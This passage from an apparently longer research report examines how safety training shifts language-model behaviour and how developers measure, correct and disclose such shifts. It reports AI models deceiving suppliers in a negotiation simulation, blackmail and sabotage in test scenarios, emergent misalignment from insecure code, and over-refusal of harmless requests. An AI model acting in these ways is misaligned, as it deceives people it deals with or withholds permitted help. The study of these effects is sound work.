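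Comparing versions of one model saved before and after a training stage is better, because they share everything up to that point. But a stage usually mixes safety examples with others, which is why the stage-by-stage results on dialects could implicate supervised fine-tuning but not its safety examples specifically. A commercial fine-tuning service may also add steps that its customers can't see. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became less willing to help with harmful requests, unlike the two open models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

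A control model removes most of these problems. It starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, but on neutral data. For refusal training, this could be ordinary requests with helpful answers of similar length. The amount matters because extra training can change behavior whatever the content. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that changing the volume of training text changed behavior. Fraser and colleagues point out that a larger dataset also means more training steps if the number of passes over the data is fixed.

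They used a control of this kind to find out whether fine-tuning itself or the content of the data had weakened their models' refusals. They had Llama answer the questions in the two datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less willing to help with harmful requests than the versions trained on the original answers, so the content of the data was the main cause.

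Reinforcement learning needs a different control because the model generates the answers it is trained on. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a control model with random rewards. The share of answers missing the requested format fell from 24 to 2.5 percent in the model trained with real rewards, but hardly changed in the control. The improvement therefore came from the real rewards, not from the extra training. A developer could use the same kind of control when training with a reward model for harmlessness.

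The experiments on views of animals switched off refusal inside a finished model. This takes fewer resources than training a control model, but it provides weaker evidence, for the reasons given there.

Varying the dose of safety training can strengthen the evidence from a control model. A developer could train separate models on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the safety examples, replacing the rest with neutral data to keep the total constant. If false refusals in Swahili rise steadily with the dose, few other explanations remain. Xue and colleagues tested two doses in their experiment on refusal triggers by training the model with two different weights on refusals.

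If a developer can train only ten models and the effect is proportional to the dose, spreading them evenly over five doses makes the estimate of the effect about 40 percent less precise than training five at each extreme. It makes sense to test the extremes first and add the middle doses if a shift appears. Similar results at 50 and 100 percent don't rule out a causal effect, because the effect can level off at a lower dose.

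### A controlled experiment on warmth

One of the best examples of a controlled design comes from research on friendliness rather than safety. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, 2026) tested whether training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate. The refusal counts given earlier for warm and cold models come from its 2025 preprint.

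The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer tone while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia.

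The abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user seemed sad and 12.1 points when the user expressed an emotion and stated a wrong belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested other explanations:

- **General damage:** scores on MMLU and a mathematics test hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
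- **Shorter answers:** the warm models wrote 734 characters on average, compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself:** the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
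- **The training method:** simply instructing three models to be warm also made them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The cold models are the most important control, because they rule out the conversations and the fine-tuning process as the main cause. But if coldness itself makes a model more accurate, as it seemed to in Llama 70B, the gap between the warm and cold models overstates the harm from warmth. Rewriting the answers without changing their tone would have given a better control. The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because training was unstable at higher rates, so the two differed in more than tone.

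The researchers report only one warm version of each model. Their statistical tests use about 440,000 answers, which makes the testing error tiny but doesn't account for noise between training runs. The agreement across the five models partly makes up for this. If that noise alone determined whether each model's error rate rose or fell, all five would move in the same direction only one time in 16.

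Refusals are another possible explanation, because the researchers left them out when calculating error rates, except on the disinformation test. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that warm training reduced Llama 70B's refusals of medical questions by 583 out of 14,000. The warm model therefore answered questions that the original had declined, and those may have been harder. If all 583 extra answers were wrong, they would add about 4 points to its error rate. That could be a substantial part of the effect on medical questions for this model, but it can't explain the result on trivia, where the warm version refused more often than the original.

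Developers studying safety training could copy most of this design, but they would need to replace the warm answers with refusals or other safety examples and count refusals as an outcome instead of excluding them.

### Difference in differences

A developer without a control model can sometimes use an unaffected slice in its place. Suppose an update combines new safety data on dangerous chemicals with many other changes. After it, false refusals of harmless chemistry questions rise from 4 to 12 percent. False refusals of harmless history questions, which have nothing to do with the safety data, rise from 2 to 5 percent. The developer takes the rise in history as the effect of everything else in the update and subtracts it:

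(12 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 5 points

Economists call this method difference in differences. It uses the same calculation as the earlier measure of unevenness, Δ(g) − Δ(h), but here the result is an estimate of a causal effect.

The answer is right only if results on chemistry and history questions would have changed by the same amount without the safety data, an assumption called parallel trends. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used the method to measure how well a model memorizes text. They compared the change in probability of passages the model had trained on with the change for unseen passages over the same period. This works well because models usually see their training passages in random order, so the two groups should be alike. Chemistry and history questions differ from each other, so other changes in the update may have affected them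 differently.

*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) has the same difficulty when it compares two model designs trained on different data. The effects of the data cancel out only if they are equal in both designs.

Lesci and colleagues also have to assume that training has no effect before it happens. This assumption fails if the "before" version has already seen some of the safety data, for example in mid-training, and the estimate then misses part of the effect. Developers can partly check for parallel trends by looking at whether the two slices moved together across versions saved before the safety data arrived.

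The result also depends on the scale. False refusals on history multiplied by 2.5. If the other changes had also multiplied those on chemistry by 2.5, the rate would have reached 10 percent without the safety data, and only 2 of the 12 points would be due to that data. Roth and Sant'Anna prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) that trends can be parallel on every scale only in special cases, such as when treatment is effectively random or when nothing would have changed without it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds that the right scale is often not obvious.

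A developer with a control model doesn't need this assumption. If a control trained on neutral data refuses 7 percent of the chemistry questions, the safety data added 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points, apart from noise.

The method also works well for measuring interactions in a controlled experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question with and without a wrong belief from the user. The warm models' error rates were 6.8 points higher than the originals' on plain questions, and 12.1 points higher when the user added both an emotion and a wrong belief. Warmth therefore raised the error rate by an extra 5.3 points when the user was emotional and mistaken.

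### Writing down the target

Once developers know what the safety ingredient changed, they can compare the changes with the target they wrote down beforehand. In the warmth experiment, the preprint's rewriting instructions were to validate users' feelings and preserve all factual details. Comforting a sad user is therefore an intended effect, and agreeing with that user that the Earth is flat is a collateral shift. Without the instruction about facts, a developer could have argued that some agreement was part of being warm.

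A target should also state how large a change would count as success. Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered their predictions before reinforcement learning. One goal was for the models to obey more often when instructed to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points, a real improvement but smaller than they had predicted, so they reported the goal as missed. Developers can treat side effects the same way by listing the slices that should stay the same and the largest change they would accept in each.

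Even so, some cases remain disputed. Suppose a developer trains a model against hate speech, and most of the hateful examples are about Muslims. Afterward the model refuses 14 percent of harmless questions about Islam and 4 percent of those about Christianity, up from 2 percent for each. Some of the refused questions are about prayer times, and others are about the strongest criticisms of a doctrine.

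The refusals about prayer times are collateral under any sensible target. The extra caution about criticism of Islamic doctrine is harder to classify. One developer might want the same rule for every religion and treat the extra caution as a shift to correct. Another might want more protection for groups that face more abuse, and accept losing some criticism in exchange. Both positions are defensible, but a developer who chooses between them after seeing the results can justify whatever the model does. The extra caution also makes the model less helpful to Muslims who ask about their own religion.

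The developer should compare the religions on matched prompts, to rule out differences in how hateful the requests are. In ordinary use, even a fair rule would produce a higher refusal rate for one religion if a larger share of the requests about it were hateful.

If nobody wrote down a target, the instructions given to the people who wrote or labeled the training data are the best substitute, because they predate the results. The developer can also ask reviewers to sort kinds of requests into those the model should refuse and those it should answer, without telling them how the model behaved.

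### Points and ratios

The verdict can also depend on how a developer measures a gap between two groups. For example, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tried to reduce dialect bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The model was trained to give tweets in African American English the same ratings on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, as it had given their standard English equivalents.

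The intended effect was mixed. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between dialects narrowed for about half of the traits. When it rated them in pairs, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. As a side effect of the training, the model refused far fewer requests to rate tweets.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, African American English | 42% | 5.46% |
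| Refused, standard English | 39% | 2.85% |
| Gap in refusals | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Ratio of answer rates | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The gap between dialects shrank slightly in percentage points but grew a great deal as a ratio of refusal rates, since the model now refused the African American English tweets nearly twice as often as the others. The ratio of answer rates, however, moved closer to 1, the value for equal treatment. So two people who both prefer ratios could disagree about whether the gap grew, depending on whether they compare refusals or answers.

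These figures can only illustrate the problem, because the rates before and after fine-tuning may not be comparable. The rates before fine-tuning come from rating tweets separately, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* does not say whether the rates after it do too. When the original model rated tweets in pairs, it refused 11 percent in both dialects. If that is the right baseline, fine-tuning opened a gap on every one of these measures. The set of tweets may also have changed, from all 2,019 pairs to the 173 set aside for testing. If it did, the gap after fine-tuning is only four or five tweets, from a single training run.

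The refusals also complicate the main result, because the researchers excluded them from the ratings. If the original model refused about 40 percent of the tweets and the fine-tuned model refused hardly any, the two sets of ratings cover different tweets, which may explain part of the change in measured bias.

Whether fewer refusals are an improvement is also debatable. The model usually refused by saying that it should not profile or judge people, which is a reasonable response to a request to rate a stranger's intelligence from a tweet. The training was meant only to equalize the ratings, so the drop in refusals is a collateral shift, and arguably a harmful one.

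Percentage points are usually the better measure of harm, because they give the number of extra people affected per hundred requests. Ratios can show that a small remaining problem falls mostly on one group, but they become unstable when both rates are low. If one group's refusal rate is 0.1 percent and another's is 0.3 percent, the ratio is 3, although the difference is one refusal in 500 requests. Developers should choose the measure when they write the target, and publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

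## Correcting a shift and deciding whether to release

A developer who confirms a harmful shift can change the training data, add examples that show where the trained behavior should not apply, limit how far the training changes the model, teach the reasons behind the intended behavior, or accept the shift and disclose it. Any correction can weaken the original safety gain or cause another shift, so developers have to test the corrected model as thoroughly as the first one.

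### Removing or diluting the data

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had a behavior shift that was found late and corrected by removing data. Its training included material on business skills and on standing up to other AI agents that try to cheat it. In the May system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". The training was not a safety intervention, but a developer could miss a shift from safety training in the same way.

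Anthropic's honesty tests had suggested an improvement. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model "more reliably honest" than two earlier ones, with far fewer important omissions. The misconduct appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and bargains with suppliers by email. Both findings can be true, because a model can be more accurate with its user and still deceive a supplier.

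Ye and colleagues write that the effect was discovered after deployment, while Anthropic's card gives no date. The card also doesn't explain how the company traced the cause, except to say that it monitors how different training environments affect alignment. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic usually forms a hypothesis about the cause and, if it involves a particular environment, trains with and without that environment.

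Anthropic left the business training out of Opus 4.8, and the misconduct did not reappear in the simulation. But the new model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Starting with $500 at the "high" effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $7,971 and Opus 4.8 with $5,787. At the maximum setting, with the same starting amount, they finished with $10,937 and $2,992, respectively. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), suspects that removing the training also made Opus 4.8 worse at resisting prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm that the removal was the cause.

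Developers can also keep the harmful data and dilute it with good examples, but this may only hide the shift. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, models trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

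Training on good data afterward had a similar result. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations could pass the standard test but still fail when the prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues note that these corrections often reduce misaligned behavior even when the cue is present, so they may still be worth making. But a developer who corrects a shift by adding data should also test prompts that resemble the data that caused the shift. For instance, if refusal examples in a question-and-answer format caused false refusals in chemistry, some of the new tests should use that format.

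Where a filter has removed too much text of one kind, reweighting what remains is another way to change the data.

### Marking the boundary

Some shifts happen because the training didn't cover cases where the trained behavior shouldn't apply. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had posted generated pictures such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

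Google intended the model to show a range of people when someone asked for a picture of football players. The invented soldiers and the refusals were collateral shifts, and users found both. Google didn't say in its post whether "tuning" meant training the model or adding instructions around it, and each would need a different correction.

The usual remedy is to add training examples from just outside the target. The best evidence for this comes from the experiment on refusal triggers. Adding matched harmless prompts prevented most false refusals, but the model complied with harmful requests more often than when general instructions were added instead.

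A model can also learn the wrong boundary from boundary examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest had no fish and were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. The model had apparently learned from the contrast between the recipes to behave badly on topics related to the sea.

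A refusal dataset could cause a similar problem. If every harmless chemistry question in it mentions homework, the model may learn that mentioning homework is what makes a question acceptable. The harmless examples therefore need to vary in every respect except being harmless.

Developers shouldn't take these examples from the tests that revealed the shift. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios similar to one of their misalignment tests. Scores on that test improved but scores on a separate set of audits did not, so the test had become less informative about the models' general behavior.

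### Narrowing the update

Another approach is to keep the safety examples and penalize changes elsewhere:

Loss = safety loss + λ × (average change in the model's answers to protected prompts)

This loss has the same form as those used in unlearning and probably the same weakness, which is that the model's behavior may seem unchanged on the protected prompts but shift on similar ones. A large λ also makes the intended safety behavior harder to learn.

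Inoculation prompting narrows what a model learns by changing the training prompts. Developers add an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, train on the same answers, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Similarly, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, although the model still learned to write such code.

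Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push toward a token is proportional to

1 − P(token | prompt)

If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 percent without the instruction and 95 percent with it, the instruction reduces training's push toward that word from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The results support this explanation, because an instruction that described the unwanted behavior worked and a closely matched one that left it out did not.

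Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating in coding tasks, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behavior in all four, but its effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, while replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that strongly produced the unwanted behavior before training tended to work best, so developers can screen candidates before training on them. The method also made the model worse at following instructions when the researchers used it on Reddit data that didn't contain the unwanted behavior, though this did not happen with coding data.

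A more serious problem is that the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still be broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, generally reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the method at an earlier stage and uses an invented token in the instruction, but every cue it tested still raised misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a more selective version did better than standard inoculation in three experiments with harmful advice. In the financial advice experiment, training on a small set of clean examples alone did better still.

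These experiments didn't involve false refusals. Suppose a developer inoculated its refusal examples with "You refuse anything that mentions weapons". A shop that sells hunting equipment might then tell the model not to refuse questions about rifles, and that instruction could bring the refusals back. A developer that uses inoculation should test the model with the kinds of instructions its business customers write.

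### Explaining the intended lesson

Training examples that give reasons can teach a model more than examples that only show the right behavior. Training on refusals that give a reason instead of a stock sentence led to fewer false refusals, and Kutasov and colleagues found something similar for misconduct. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model engaged in such misconduct 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

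It was more efficient to train on a very different kind of example, conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from 85 million tokens of scenarios, a rate of about 1 percent. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

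The rewritten answers probably differed from the originals in more than the reasons they gave, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanation. It also measured misconduct, so it can't show whether explanations would prevent shifts in areas such as dialect or religion.

Before fine-tuning, developers can also train the model on documents that explain how it should behave. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method by Chloe Li and others, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents describing the desired behavior so that later fine-tuning generalizes as intended.

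### Accepting a shift and disclosing it

Developers sometimes release a model with a known shift because correcting it would cost too much or take too long. The Opus 4.8 card discloses several regressions, including one on a bias test. Some passages in the test give enough information to answer a question about people from different groups. According to Mowshowitz, accuracy on these questions was 88 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 81 percent for Opus 4.7 and 72 percent for Opus 4.8, which often responded that the answer could not be determined. Training against stereotypes could cause this kind of excessive caution, but the scores alone don't show that it did.

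The card also warns that answers to contested political questions can shift toward views associated with the language of the request, and that the model's willingness to help with some sensitive requests can depend on which country it infers the user is in. The warning is useful, but it doesn't name the languages or give the size of the shifts, so a company with customers in Turkey can't tell whether it applies to them. A disclosure should give the affected subset of requests, the estimated shift and its uncertainty. The card does this for knowledge tests, where it reports accuracy of 92.9 percent in English and 82.9 percent in Igbo.

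Customers also need to be able to find the disclosure. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The post didn't mention that the model had become worse at negotiating. A business that wanted an agent to bargain with suppliers would have found the decline reported on page 109 of the system card.

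### A tolerance fixed before testing

A release rule should require evidence that any loss is small. Many developers would treat a shift as harmless if it is not statistically significant, but a test with few prompts can easily miss a large loss. A better rule fixes a tolerance T for each slice before testing, and passes the slice only if

upper end of the 90% interval for the loss ≤ T

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The table applies the rule with a tolerance of 2 points and shows gains as negative losses.

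| Estimated loss | 90% interval | Statistically significant? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | No | Pass |
| 0.4 | −4.2 to 5.0 | No | Do not pass; test more prompts |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Pass |
| 3.0 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Yes | Do not pass; correct the shift |

The two slices with an estimated loss of 0.4 points look the same if a developer reports only the estimate or the lack of significance. In one, the data rule out any loss much above 1.4 points. In the other, the loss could be as large as 5 points, and the developer would need about eight times as many prompts to lower that limit to 2 points if the estimate stayed the same. The slice with a loss of 1.0 points has a real shift that the developer had decided to accept.

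For false refusals, if the true rate is p in both models, the number of prompts needed per model is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / T²

With a rate of 3 percent and a tolerance of 2 points, the developer needs 900 prompts for an 80 percent chance of passing. If the new model's rate has risen by 1 point, the developer needs about 4,200 for the same chance, because the true increase is closer to the 2-point limit.

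Each slice has to pass on its own, so testing more slices makes a model with no shifts more likely to fail at least one. This is a different problem from the false alarms described earlier, and it doesn't make it easier for a bad slice to get through. If a model with no shifts had only an 80 percent chance of passing each of 40 slices, it would almost certainly fail at least one. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing all 40, the developer needs about 2,500 prompts per slice, assuming the slices are independent.

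The tolerance for a shift should depend on the harm it could cause. Two extra refusals per hundred requests for a poem matter much less than two per hundred questions about an overdose. The tolerance should also apply to the total change over time, so a developer should compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, the developer could accept a loss of 2 points four times and end up with a loss of 8.

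The rule doesn't account for the safety gain, so a company might reasonably release a model that fails on one slice if the intervention prevents a much more serious harm. The company should then record and publish the exception rather than raise the tolerance, because changing the tolerance after seeing the result would make the rule meaningless.

### Why a clean result may not last

A model can pass every test and still have a hidden link between two behaviors, which later training can bring out. In October 2026, Hahm and colleagues created such links by training models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this training, the models showed almost no sign of either trait.

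The researchers then trained the models to show only one of the traits, such as the rubber-duck style, using examples that never mentioned the other. The other trait appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models that received this training without first being trained on the documents. Training on a similar behavior, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the other trait at most 10 percent of the time, so a test after the wrong kind of training could miss the link between the traits.

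The links could also form chains. When the researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style alone made the model recommend whisky, even though no document mentioned both the style and whisky. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, including when the researchers skipped the second training and only instructed the model to show the first trait.

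| Trait trained or requested | Linked trait | Linked trait after an instruction alone | Trait linked only through a chain, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 100% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | 71% |
| Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 64% |

Unlearning the linked trait before the second training prevented it from appearing, but a developer must know about the link to do this. Comparing the traits' directions inside the model wouldn't reliably reveal the link. When the researchers steered the model toward one trait, after removing any overlap with the other's direction, the other trait still appeared in up to 60 to 80 percent of answers.

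These links were unusually easy to form because the researchers wrote the documents to present each pairing of traits as an established fact. Real training data is much less consistent. They also used only ten questions per trait, and their error bars cover repeated answers but not repeated training runs. We don't yet know whether ordinary pretraining creates similar links.

The experiment matters most for developers who train models on documents about the models' intended character. Kutasov and colleagues hope to benefit from the same effect, so that after training on such documents, training on a few of Claude's traits brings out the whole character. But if the documents also describe a trait that turns out to be harmful in some settings, later training on a good trait could bring out the harmful one too.

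Developers should therefore repeat the slice tests after every later stage of training, and so should any company that fine-tunes a released model for its own customers. Developers can also get an early warning with little effort by instructing the current model to behave the way the next stage will teach it to, then running the slice tests before that training begins.
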